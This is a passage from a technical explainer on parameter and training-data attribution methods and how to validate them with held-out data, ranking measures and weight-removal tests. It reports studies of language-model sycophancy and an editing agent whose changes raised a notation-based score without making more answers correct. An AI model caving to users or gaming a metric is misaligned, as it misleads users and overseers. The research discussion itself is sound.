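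In the same digit-recognition network, the first-order prediction for each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in test loss. This is encouraging, but the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were too small by the same proportion, as with the missing third in our example.

Some of TracIn's shortcuts save computation and are sensible for ranking examples, but they discard information needed to rank the parameters of a whole network. For their main test on photographs, Garima and colleagues used only the gradients of the last layer. That was enough to put over 80% of the mislabelled examples in the top fifth of the ranking, but it leaves out the parameters in earlier layers. On a larger dataset, they also compressed the last layer's gradient into 1,472 numbers by random projection, which approximately preserves dot products but mixes that layer's parameters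 together.

TracIn also differs from the influence function in that it measures what a small training step on an example does to the test loss, while the influence function estimates what retraining without the example would do. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. When they left H⁻¹ out of the influence function, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful, because pixel values are never negative. With H⁻¹, many of those images turned out to be harmful. In such a classifier, TracIn's gradient products have the same signs as the scores without H⁻¹. TracIn would therefore mark every image with the test label as helpful at every checkpoint, since a small step on any of them would lower the test loss.

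### Multiplying movement by the average gradient

The missing third of the loss change in the two-weight example is easy to recover. Loss Change Allocation, the method that Lan and colleagues developed, gives a parameter the credit

movement of the parameter × average of ∂L/∂θᵢ along the step.

Here w₂ moves by −0.5. The original example's derivative for w₂ goes from −0.5 to −1 and averages −0.75, so w₂'s credit is 0.375, which is exactly the rise in loss. The credit for w₁ is 0 because w₁ didn't move.

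In a deep network, the derivative doesn't change linearly over a training step, so Lan and colleagues average it with Simpson's rule, which weights its values at the start, middle and end of the step by 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. They divided the steps into smaller pieces until the error was below 0.001 for each step and below 1% over the whole run. Their version uses the loss on the full training set, which makes it much slower than ordinary training. To study one behaviour, we can use the loss on a selection set instead.

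As with integrated gradients, the credits add up to the change in loss whatever path the parameters take, but each parameter's share depends on the path. If both weights rise together from 0 to 1.5, each gets half the credit for the fall in the original example's loss. If w₁ finishes moving before w₂ starts, w₁ gets three-quarters. Lan and colleagues use the path the optimiser took, which is the natural choice for describing a run, although another path to the same final weights could have given different credits.

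The credits take the signs of the movements and gradients into account, so they also account for back-and-forth motion, which is common. In one image network, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average, and its gradient changed sign every 9.5. Such a weight can travel a long way while its helpful and harmful steps nearly cancel. Loss Change Allocation measures the net result but doesn't identify which examples caused it.

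### Splitting a run by parameter, example and step

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by dividing a model's output among parameters, training examples and steps at once. It extends an earlier decomposition for plain gradient descent to AdamW, an optimiser that many people use to train language models. Unlike plain gradient descent, AdamW moves each parameter along a running average of recent gradients (momentum), divides that movement by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step (weight decay).

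For a given input, they write

final output = initial output + contributions of examples + contributions of weight decay.

The contribution of one example, through one parameter, in one step is

(average derivative of the output along the step) × (the example's part of the parameter's movement).

The first factor is the same as in Loss Change Allocation, but with an output in place of the loss. The second comes from the optimiser's formula and is minus the learning rate times the example's gradient, weighted by momentum and divided by the square root of the running average of squared gradients. Because of momentum, an example keeps contributing in the steps after its batch. If momentum keeps 0.9 of its average at each step, the example's gradient has a weight of 0.1 at first (ignoring a correction early in training), then 0.09, then 0.081.

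The same decomposition works for a loss, the difference between two outputs, and the signals inside a network. If we apply it to a loss and sum all the terms for each parameter, we get Loss Change Allocation. If we use only the derivative at the start of the step and leave out AdamW's additions, we get the step-by-step version of TracIn, except for its sign.

Weight decay gets a separate term because it changes even weights that no example is changing. Suppose the step that moved w₂ also had a decay of 0.1, so that each weight lost a tenth of its value. On the original example, the output would fall from 2.5 to 1.75. Of this change of −0.75, the training example contributes −0.5 through w₂, and weight decay contributes −0.2 through w₁ and −0.05 through w₂. Treating decay as separate from the examples is partly a convention, because the amount of decay depends on how large the weight already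 is, and earlier examples may have made it large.

Eichin and colleagues arrange the contributions in a tensor whose axes are the training steps, parameters, training examples, predicted examples and outputs. Adding over steps, training examples and outputs gives each parameter a score for a prediction, and adding these scores over a layer's parameters gives a score for the layer. Keeping the steps separate shows when a layer contributed. To compare layers over many predictions, they add a layer's signed contributions for each prediction and output before taking magnitudes. Contributions with opposite signs can therefore cancel between parameters in the same layer, but not between predictions.

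The theorem guarantees that the terms add up, but a computer has to estimate each average derivative from a limited number of points along the step. Eichin and colleagues checked how often the reconstructed outputs gave the same classification as the trained network. With 10 points per step, the classifications matched in only 74.8% of cases for a small Transformer (the architecture behind most language models), compared with 99.7% and 99.8% for two image networks. With 100 points, they matched in every case for all three. This suggests that a coarse average can be badly wrong for one network even when it works well for others. The check tests only the numerical averaging. It can't show whether each parameter has the right score, because swapping the scores of two parameters would leave the total unchanged.

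### A pruning test and two case studies

A pruning experiment tests the parameter scores more directly. In a small image network, Eichin and colleagues kept the highest-scoring parameters and set the rest to zero, leaving the output layer intact. They compared the result with an established method that repeatedly deletes small weights and retrains. With 70% to 99% of parameters deleted, the two methods had comparable test accuracy over five runs. The outputs of the network pruned with ExPLAIND also stayed closer to those of the original network at every pruning level.

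The scoring method matches a competing method that retrains, without retraining itself, which is good evidence that the scores find weights whose removal has a large effect in this network. The closeness of the outputs is weaker evidence, because retraining changes the competing network's outputs. Comparisons with random deletion and with weight times gradient, both without retraining, would make the experiment more convincing.

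The test's success is also somewhat surprising, since the scores measure training contribution. A weight that started at 2 and never moved scores 0, so this experiment would delete it even if the network needed it. Training contribution and importance to the network agree better if most weights start near zero, because then most of a weight's final value comes from training. That may be why the scores worked for pruning here, and it suggests that they would do worse on a fine-tuned model, whose weights start from useful values.

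Eichin and colleagues also used the scores to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. Their Transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113. By about step 800 it fitted nearly all its training examples, but its accuracy on new ones was still close to zero. That accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939. The output layer contributed most during memorisation. The contributions of the attention and middle layers peaked next, and the input embeddings became important late, when weight decay also had its greatest relative influence. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers first learn a useful representation of the numbers and that the outer layers then align with it.

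They tested this by copying the attention layer and the first middle layer from the finished network into a new one whose other weights were random. The new network learned the general rule within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Copying the attention layer alone had the same effect. These results support the conclusion well because they don't rely on the scores. They also show that a layer with a low score late in training can still be essential. The attention layer's contributions were shrinking by then only because the layer had stopped changing the outputs.

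The second case study used EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before about step 60,000, most of the reduction in loss came through the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Later, more of it came through the attention layers, which move information between tokens. These results come from simulated updates rather than the model's actual training. Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each of 37 checkpoints, using a newly sampled batch with the same mix of languages as the original data. The terms reproduced the average loss change of about −0.0006 with an error less than a ten-thousandth of that size. This confirms the arithmetic for the 37 simulated steps, but we don't know how well they represent all the steps between the checkpoints.

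These compromises come from the size of the tensor. For the grokking Transformer, with 1,939 steps, 4,000 training examples and 115 outputs, the tensor would contain nearly 900 million numbers for each parameter and each predicted example. If we want scores only for parameters, we can add up the examples' gradients before multiplying, which avoids most of the storage. We can also skip steps. In a digit-recognition network, the decomposition still gave accurate predictions using only the 60% of steps that changed the held-out loss most.

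Even so, Eichin and colleagues report that applying the method once in full to their small models took about 20 hours on a recent H200 graphics processor, while all the training and retraining took less than 5 hours on part of an older A100. For EuroLLM, simulating one step took about 15 minutes on a single processor, so the method is practical for a large model if we limit it to a few isolated steps.

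### Exact sums and missing examples

The contributions add up exactly to the final output, but removing an example would not remove just its contribution, because every later step would then start from different weights. Suppose the two-weight model again starts at (2, 0.5) and trains in turn on two copies of the example with inputs (0, 1) and target 0, at a learning rate of 1. The first copy moves w₂ to 0. The model then fits the second copy, so training on it changes neither weight. For the output on the original example, the exact contributions are −0.5 for the first copy and 0 for the second. But if we drop the first copy, the second moves w₂ to 0 instead, and the final output is still 2.

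Garima and colleagues use duplicates to argue against measuring influence by removal. Deleting one copy may have no effect even though the copies together are influential, so a method that predicts the effect of deletion would miss the influence of both. This is a fair objection to the influence function. But giving all the credit to whichever copy came first isn't obviously better, and it wouldn't help someone decide which copy to delete.

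The same problem affects parameters. If training takes the weights from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5), each contributes half of the output of 3. If we freeze w₂ at 0 and train again, w₁ rises to 3 and the output is still 3. Real networks compensate less completely. In one image network, the last layer had on balance been raising the loss. When Lan and colleagues froze it, the other layers lowered the loss by less than before, but the network still reached a lower loss. Freezing the first layer had not produced a lower loss. A harmful total is therefore a reason to try freezing a layer, but the loss may improve by less than the score suggests, or not at all.

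To predict what would happen without an example, we have to follow the difference that it made through the later steps. Let δ be the difference in the weights between a run without the example and a run with it. Under plain gradient descent, each later step changes this difference to about

δ − ηHδ,

where H is now the Hessian of that step's batch loss. In the run with two copies, dropping the first leaves w₂ higher by 0.5. The second derivative and the learning rate are both 1, so the next step reduces the difference to 0, which is correct. Garima and colleagues mention an earlier method that uses second derivatives in this way to follow an example through batches that don't contain it.

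If an example gets a small extra weight ε at every step, the resulting parameter difference δ stops changing when Hδ = −ε∇ℓ, and solving for δ gives the influence function. So H⁻¹ accounts for how later training responds to the change, which TracIn and ExPLAIND leave out. ExPLAIND can describe an actual run exactly without assuming that the run reached a minimum, but it doesn't predict a different run.

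AdamW creates a further difficulty within a single step. ExPLAIND treats the running average of squared gradients as fixed, although removing an example would change it. Suppose the first batch contains two examples, whose gradients for some parameter are 3 and 1. AdamW divides the average gradient, 2, by its own size, so the parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate. ExPLAIND attributes three-quarters of this movement to the first example. Without that example, the gradient would be 1, which AdamW would also divide by its own size, so the parameter would move just as far.

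Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe one training run and are not causal. In one of their tests, both their scores and TracIn's barely predicted the outputs of networks retrained on random halves of the data.

### When accumulated movement predicts importance

All of these methods need gradients from training. Recording only how far the weights moved would be much easier, but a large movement can have little effect on the loss, as it did in Speck and Shepard's paired language models. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) reports that how useful movement is depends on when it is measured. While a small Transformer was learning modular arithmetic, the size of recent movement was almost uncorrelated with what was reducing the loss at that moment. After training converged, accumulated movement had a correlation of 0.98 with total importance. Xu's explanation is that accumulated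 movement adds up many momentary contributions.

The evidence for this is thin. Xu studied directions in weight space, each of which combines many parameters, so the result may not apply to individual weights. The experiment during learning used one run of a network with 315,000 parameters, examined at nine points in time. Xu estimated importance from gradients, to first order, and did not remove a direction and measure the loss, despite calling the experiment a causal intervention. The estimate had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual change in total loss, so it is a reasonable but imperfect substitute. Xu mentions the figure of 0.98 only briefly, as an additional finding.

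Xu's main formula multiplies the training gradient, the test gradient and a measure of how stable the direction is. Its correlation with the estimated importance was 0.75 at the best of four window lengths, but only 0.21 at the shortest. The formula and the estimate both contain the test gradient, which accounts for some of the correlation.

The difference between the two results for movement is still plausible. Loss Change Allocation multiplies movement by gradient, so the distance a weight travels predicts its contribution only if most of that movement lowered the loss, and by similar amounts per unit of distance. That may be true for a few dominant directions over a whole run, but it is less likely for individual weights that reverse direction every few steps.

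## How readouts are tested and what their accuracy figures mean

Xu's correlation of 0.98 is only between two estimates. A more convincing test is to change the chosen parameters and measure the result, or to compare them with an answer that researchers fixed in advance. The test should also use examples that played no part in choosing the parameters.

### Separate examples for choosing, tuning and reporting

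A sound test has three steps. First, the readout scores the parameters on the selection set, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones. Second, the researcher compares results on a separate development set to settle the remaining choices, such as how many parameters to keep. Third, after fixing the parameters, the measure of success and the comparisons, the researcher runs the test once on the held-out set and reports the result. If a disappointing result leads the researcher to change how many parameters to keep, the held-out set has served as a development set, and the next test needs new examples.

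*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test an AI agent that edited the weights of a small language model. The agent could freely study 495 differential equations and evaluate up to 50 edits per run on another 150. It never saw the 248 and 450 equations in the two final test sets. The development results alone would overstate the best edit's accuracy, because the best of 50 scores is likely to be high partly by luck. If all 50 edits were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 2.2 standard errors too high. With 150 right-or-wrong questions and a true success rate of 50%, that is about 9 percentage points. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because the scores of edits tested on the same questions tend to err in the same direction. Testing on held-out equations removes the need to estimate it.

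Testing on held-out examples does not help if the score measures the wrong thing. On second-order equations in the first final test set, the agent's edits raised the target score by 24% to 32%. That score compared the notation of an answer with a reference solution, and Koltcov and colleagues found that the edits improved the notation without making more solutions correct.

### Why reused examples mislead

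The noise in a parameter's score comes from the choice of examples, because the score varies from one example to the next. The gradient is exact for a given network and example.

Suppose a million parameters have no true effect on a behaviour, and their average scores on the selection set vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The 1,000 parameters with the highest scores average about 3.4 on that set, but about zero on new examples. Adding up their selection-set scores doesn't cancel the errors, because choosing the highest scores favours positive errors.

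A readout can find real effects even if they shrink on new data. If the parameters' true effects vary as much as the noise, the estimated effects of the top 0.1% average about 4.8 on the selection set and 2.4 on new examples, so the readout exaggerated them by a factor of two.

Neuroscientists face the same problem, which they call circular analysis or double dipping, because brain recordings offer many places to look. It can arise when researchers select brain regions by a statistical criterion and then run a further analysis on those regions with the same data. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of autobiographical memory, cites Kriegeskorte and colleagues, whose 2009 paper is a standard reference on the problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which a manipulation has no overall effect on the firing of neurons, so the researchers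 split the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The less active neurons now seem to have become more active, but many of them just happened to be less active than usual when first measured.

This can happen unintentionally. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between preliminary plots and preliminary tests until they lose track of which came first. Letting data guide the choice also has benefits. In *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) note that it lets researchers adapt to differences between experiments and find effects where earlier work had not looked. The purpose of a readout is to choose parameters from data, so the practical remedy is to measure the chosen parameters' effect on different data.

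### How different the new examples are

Held-out examples can range from another question of the same kind to a different task, so success on them can mean different things. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested several kinds. They studied factual sycophancy, in which a language model gives up a correct answer because the user doubts it or prefers a wrong one. They scored the weights of two models by multiplying each weight by its gradient on 512 examples of this behaviour. They then set 1,000 weights to zero, excluding those that seemed important for other tasks. The table shows how often one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave in to the user after this change.

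| Held-out examples | Original model (%) | Chosen weights removed (%) | Random weights removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same wording | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 |
| New questions, close paraphrases | 57.6 | 40.3 | 57.5 |
| New dataset, same wording | 58.9 | 39.0 | 58.9 |
| New questions, user hopes for a certain answer | 57.7 | 38.7 | 57.5 |
| New questions, user gives an argument | 89.7 | 55.4 | 89.3 |

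The first row shows that the chosen weights matter beyond the questions used to select them. The paraphrases make it unlikely that these weights merely respond to a phrase such as "I believe the answer is". The new dataset reduces the risk that the result comes from peculiarities of the original question collections, and the last two rows extend the result to forms of pressure absent from the selection set.

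The meaning of success on a new task depends on the researcher's goal. Removing the same weights also made the models less responsive to experts and textbooks. When a reliable source named the correct answer, Llama's log-odds for that answer moved less than half as far as before. This is evidence of a shared mechanism, which is useful for studying how models use new information, but it is a harmful side effect if the goal is only to remove sycophancy.

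A new training run tests the method for choosing parameters, because we usually cannot reuse the parameters chosen in an earlier run. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so the fiftieth neuron in one run has no natural counterpart in a run with a different random start. We therefore have to repeat the whole selection in the new network. If the newly chosen parameters also pass the test, the readout probably works for that kind of network and training. Runs that start from the same pretrained model are easier to compare weight by weight.

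### Precision and recall

If researchers know which parameters are the targets, they can measure a readout's recall, the share of targets it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged parameters that are targets. A readout that flags every parameter has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without precision or some other measure of false alarms.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the targets are. If a readout finds 60% of the targets in a million-parameter network and wrongly flags 10% of the other parameters, most of the parameters it flags will be non-targets when targets are rare.

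| | Targets are 15% of parameters | Targets are 0.05% of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | 150,000 | 500 |
| Targets found | 90,000 | 300 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 85,000 | 99,950 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 51% | 0.3% |

The readout discriminates equally well in both cases. In the second, 997 of every 1,000 flagged parameters are wrong, so it would be useless for choosing weights to delete. But the scores still contain some information, since the precision is six times what random choice would give. Precision can only be interpreted alongside the share of parameters that are targets.

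### Measures of ranking

Precision and recall depend on the cutoff, but ROC AUC measures the whole ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores above a randomly chosen non-target, with ties counting half. Suppose two targets score 5 and 2, and three non-targets score 4, 1 and 0. The first target scores above all three non-targets and the second scores above two, so the target scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and a value below 0.5 means that targets tend to score lower than non-targets.

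Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose AUC for the test in *LACUNA*, in which they trained invented personal details into parameters fixed in advance. The details to be forgotten could occupy 15% of the eligible weights. They chose AUC partly because it does not depend on the share of weights that are targets. That makes it good for comparing readouts across networks, but it also means that a readout can have a high AUC and very low precision. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that people easily misread ROC plots when targets are rare, and they recommend plotting precision against recall.

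If the scores of targets and non-targets follow bell curves of equal width, the readout in the table has an AUC of about 0.86 whether targets are 15% or 0.05% of parameters. But if we raise the cutoff until we keep exactly as many parameters as there are targets, about 55% of those we keep are targets in the 15% case, compared with only about 19 of the 500, or 4%, in the 0.05% case.

AUC also doesn't measure whether an old cutoff still works. Shapira and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise sycophantic responses from a model's internal signals. On a new form of pressure, the classifier still ranked responses fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79, but its accuracy at the original cutoff fell to 51%, which is chance.

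The choice of score can also inflate an AUC. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring how an unlearning method had changed each weight and reported the highest AUC for each method. This favours the methods, so it would have weakened a claim that they succeeded. But the AUCs still stayed close to 0.5, which strengthens the paper's conclusion that existing methods locate the stored details poorly.

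When the true answer is a measured quantity rather than a yes-or-no label, researchers often use a rank correlation. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the predicted and measured values with their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. It is 1 if the orders agree exactly, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores errors of scale, so the influence function's predicted shifts in the earlier example, which were three times too small, would still have a rank correlation of 1 with the actual shifts.

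Rank correlation counts every part of the ordering equally, so it can mislead when only the top matters. A readout that identified exactly the 1,000 most important of a million parameters and ordered the rest at random would have a rank correlation of only about 0.003. Another could score almost 1 by ordering the rest well, even if it scrambled the top 1,000.

### Predicting the outputs of retrained models

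The linear datamodeling score applies rank correlation to methods that trace a network's outputs to its training examples. It comes from *TRAK* (2023), which presents one such method. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for instance 100 subsets that each contain half of it.
2. Train several networks on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs on a test example.
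3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the training examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs across the subsets.
5. Repeat the comparison for other test examples and average the correlations.

With 100 subsets and five seeds, this takes 500 training runs, so researchers mostly use it on small networks.

The score measures how well a method predicts the outputs of retrained networks, which is a demanding test of whether the method has identified influential examples. It does not test whether the method has correctly located those examples' effects within the network, because errors in the shares assigned to individual parameters can cancel when the shares are added to give an example's total effect, as can happen with influence functions.

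### What to compare the result with

The basic comparison is with a random set of parameters, which should resemble the chosen set. If a readout selects large weights from an early layer, removing them may do more damage than removing typical weights, even if the gradients were uninformative. Shapira and colleagues therefore divided each matrix's weights into ten groups by size and drew as many random weights from each group as the readout had selected there. Removing the random weights hardly changed sycophancy (see the table above), so neither the size of the selected weights nor their distribution across the matrices explains the effect.

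A single random set of parameters may perform unusually well or badly. In *DV-Lens* (2026), interventions on chosen columns of language models' weight matrices succeeded 30.8% of the time on average, against 3.1% for random columns of similar size from the same matrices. Each comparison used only one random draw, so we don't know how much the 3.1% would vary, but the gap is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

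The number of random draws matters more in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which examines a network that classifies sprays of particles. A chosen set of six attention heads (parts of attention layers) gave the network an AUC of 0.953. The average for 200 random sets of six was 0.869, but eight of those sets did at least as well as the chosen one. Some random sets scored above 0.93 and others below 0.65, so a comparison with only one of them could have made the chosen heads look either ordinary or remarkable. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), 20 random draws are enough to reach the conventional 5% significance level, because a result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21.

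Another comparison is to remove the largest weights. This requires no examples or gradients, so if it works as well as the readout, the readout's extra computation has gained nothing. But agreeing with weight size doesn't show that a readout is correct. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) notes that people commonly assume large weights mark important features but have rarely checked.

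Running the same analysis on a network with random weights can reveal results that come from the analysis itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain locations that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Testing a million parameters that have no effect, at a significance threshold of one in a thousand, would likewise produce about 1,000 false discoveries.

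Correcting for multiple tests removes some errors of this kind, but not all. The same work analysed a language model with random weights and found that a simple classifier could still predict, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive. For a readout, the equivalent check is to score the parameters of a randomised network with the same architecture. If the same layers score highly there, the scores probably reflect the architecture and not what the network learned. This check would be useful for the large early-layer gradients that Levin and colleagues found.

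Selecting weights for other behaviours shows how specific a chosen set is. When Shapira and colleagues repeated their selection with newly sampled examples of sycophancy, 70% to 85% of the 1,000 weights were the same. Selecting for responsiveness to reliable sources recovered about a third of the sycophancy weights, and selecting for factual retrieval recovered far fewer. Two random sets of 1,000 from billions of weights would normally share none. The overlap of a third should be compared with 70% to 85% rather than 100%, because even repeating the selection for sycophancy does not recover the whole set.

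### Why a good readout can score below the maximum

The measured answer may be noisy. In the datamodeling score, networks trained on the same subset differ because of their random seeds. This adds variation that no method could predict from the subset. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, express the effect as

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

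Here R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. The true correlation is the one we would measure by averaging over infinitely many runs. Noise leaves the covariance with the predictions unchanged but multiplies the variance of the measured outputs by 1 + λ/R, so the square root of that factor appears in the denominator. The formula is exact for ordinary correlation, and rank correlation behaves similarly.

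For an image network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, λ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For a language model fine-tuned to match questions with answers, λ was 0.19, and a perfect method would score 0.98 with five runs. With five runs, a score of 0.7 is therefore close to the ceiling for the image network but well short of it for the language model. *TRAK* also reports lower scores where only one network per subset was available instead of five. Vary and colleagues show that the differences between two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it.

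Using few subsets also slightly lowers the estimated rank correlation. If the true value is 0.5 and the data follow a bell curve, the estimate averages about 0.41 with four subsets and just over 0.495 with 100. Vary and colleagues correct this bias as well, and with the correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate an estimate as 96 without it.

A planted answer can also be inexact because it records which parameters the training data could update, and some of these may have barely changed or may have moved without affecting the behaviour. If only half of the planted parameters store anything, a readout that ranks this half above everything else but cannot distinguish the other half from the rest of the network has an AUC of 0.75, although it makes no real mistake. Using another attribution method as the answer would not solve the problem because, as Boglioni and colleagues argue, it would show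 only that the two methods agree.

A test that removes one component at a time can miss redundant components. If two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough, removing one changes nothing and removing both destroys the behaviour. A readout that flags both will look wrong if the test removes one and right if it removes both. The datamodeling score has a similar weakness because it adds up scores for single examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case in which four subsets produce a result and two don't, a difference that sums of individual scores can't capture. This could happen if there are two pairs of duplicate examples and the network must train on one from each pair. Four of the six ways to choose two examples would then work. All four examples are equally valuable, so every choice has the same predicted total, and the rank correlation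 is undefined.

Several sets of parameters may also be equally good. If either of two separate groups of neurons can produce a behaviour, and the reference answer lists only one of them, a readout that finds the other has a precision of zero. Collecting more examples won't help, because the two groups are alternatives. A better test would remove each group in turn while keeping the other, and measure whether the behaviour remains.

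## Evidence from removing the selected parameters

A removal test shows whether the trained network depends on the selected parameters for a behaviour, but not how those parameters got their values. It also can't distinguish a parameter that stores an answer from one that only passes it along, because removing either can break the computation.

### What to put in a removed parameter's place

Removing a parameter means replacing its value with another number, usually zero, because a weight of zero passes no signal. Zero can be a poor choice for a whole neuron. Suppose a neuron's output varies with the input between 9 and 11 and averages 10. Training has fitted the later layers to values near 10, so an output of zero may break the network even if it doesn't use the variation. Setting the output to the mean of 10 removes only the variation. If the network fails with zero but works with the mean,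 it needs the neuron's constant output but not the information the neuron carries about the input.

The selected parameters can also be reset to their values before training. This removes only the change that training made, so the test comes closer to measuring what training contributed. For a fine-tuned language model, the values before fine-tuning are a sensible reference because the original model worked with them. In a network trained from scratch, the starting values are random, and resetting a layer to them can disrupt every layer after it.

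### Collapse after removing 1,500 weights

Datta and colleagues tested weight times gradient, with the sign reversed, by setting the weights with extreme scores to zero in LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, language models with about 3, 4 and 12 billion parameters. The benchmarks were HumanEval and HumanEval+, which ask for short programs; GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems; and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. They fine-tuned the models on related training data before removing any weights.

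The researchers scored every weight in the attention and MLP layers, ranked all the scores together, and removed the weights with the lowest scores, the highest scores or the largest absolute scores. For comparison, they removed the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by weight value alone.

Removing about 1,500 selected weights, or one in two million, reduced LLaMA3.2-3B's score almost to zero on most of the benchmarks. The other models also degraded sharply with no more than two weights per million removed. Removing weights chosen by gradient or weight value alone did not consistently cause collapse. With 4,000 selected weights removed, Qwen3-4B could no longer write the body of a simple function and instead repeated fragments of the function's description. With 8,000 removed, it answered a question about a boy called Greg by repeating his name. Every version with weights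 removed by gradient or weight value answered both problems correctly.

The comparisons with gradient and weight value are stricter than a comparison with random weights would be, since removing 1,500 random weights from 3 billion would probably do nothing. A random set matched for layer and weight size, like the one Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy, would still be useful because the selected weights lie mostly in the last layers. In Gemma3-12B, up to 6,665 of roughly 24,000 came from the last layer alone. Removing large weights from these layers might be unusually damaging even if they were chosen without the gradient.

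Datta and colleagues do not make clear whether the selection and test data were separate. They write that they computed gradients on "the evaluation set of the corresponding task" and measured performance on "a held-out evaluation set". These could be two sets of questions, or one set held out only from fine-tuning. They did separate the data in another experiment, on editing facts, where they chose layers using 10% of the samples and tested on the rest.

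Reusing the questions probably can't explain the collapse. Chance can give a useless weight a high score, but removing useless weights doesn't stop a model from writing code. Reuse matters more when the effect is small, as in their experiment on quantization, which saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits. They rounded most weights to 4 bits and kept the highest-scoring 5% or 10% of weight groups at 16 bits, again using gradients from the evaluation set. LLaMA3.2-3B then solved 35.2% of the programming problems on average, compared with 34.8% when they chose the groups using a score from Optimal Brain Surgeon and 29.2% when they chose groups at random. The standard errors were 1.6, 0.5 and 2.4 points, respectively, so the lead over Optimal Brain Surgeon could easily be noise. For Gemma3-12B, the results from random choice and all the single scores were within a point of each other.

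### Why removing the lowest-scoring weights also causes collapse

Removing the weights with the most negative scores damaged the models about as badly as removing the highest-scoring weights, even though the first-order estimate predicts that removing the most negative-scoring weights lowers the loss.

A variant of the two-weight model shows how this can happen. Let w₁ = 10 and w₂ = −8, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1.9. The output is 2, the loss is 0.005, and both derivatives are 0.1. The scores are −1 for w₁ and 0.8 for w₂. According to its score, removing w₁ should lower the loss by 1, but it changes the output to −8 and raises the loss by 49. Removing w₂ raises the loss by 32.8. The curvature term contributes 50 to the change for w₁ and 32 to the change for w₂, while the slope term, which determines the sign of the score, contributes only −1 and 0.8.

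If the curvature dominates, the gradient probably still helps to find damaging weights because squared gradients roughly approximate curvature. Replacing the second derivative in the Optimal Brain Damage saliency with gᵢ² gives ½gᵢ²θᵢ², which is half the square of weight times gradient. On a single example, the absolute score therefore ranks weights exactly as this approximate saliency does. Over many examples the two rankings differ because signed scores can cancel, but a large score of either sign should still tend to indicate a weight whose removal has a large effect.

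Upsetting the balance between positive and negative scores may add to the damage. Datta and colleagues found that the average score in every layer was close to zero because positive and negative scores cancelled. Apart from the sign, the sum of a layer's scores is the rate at which the loss changes as we scale up the whole layer, and training should already have removed most of the benefit of such scaling. In the variant model, w₁ and w₂ nearly cancel. Removing both takes the output to 0 and the loss to only 1.8, far below the loss from removing either alone. Removing weights of one sign could upset a similar balance in a language model. But removing weights by absolute score, which removes both signs, also caused collapse, so lost balance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

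Gradually shrinking the lowest-scoring weights would be a good way to test the role of curvature. In the variant model, shrinking w₁ by 1% makes the output exactly right, as the score predicts, but shrinking it by 10% raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.405. If the loss of a language model also fell at first and then rose steeply, the scores would be correct about small changes, and the collapse would come from the size of the step. The test should record the loss on fixed text as well as benchmark scores, because when a model generates text, its mistakes become part of its later input, which can turn a moderate rise in loss into complete failure.

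### Fragile parameters and parameters for a behaviour

If a model only repeats one word after some of its weights are removed, it can't solve mathematics problems. The model may have needed those weights to produce ordinary text, so its failure doesn't show that they had anything to do with mathematics.

In some models, removing very few weights is enough to severely damage performance. Researchers call these super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports the effects of setting previously published super weights to zero in five models. In OLMo-1B, perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, rose by a factor of 3,663, equivalent to a rise in loss of about 8.2. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, fell to 27%, close to guessing. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen by size had no measurable effect,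 which suggests that size alone does not make a weight critical. The effect also depends on unusually large signals in each family of models.

Some measures can hide severe damage to a model. Removing the selected parameters from OLMo-7B raised perplexity by a factor of about 4,400 but lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A badly damaged model can still rank four given answers fairly well, so someone who looked only at ARC-Easy might conclude that the weights had a moderate role in answering science questions.

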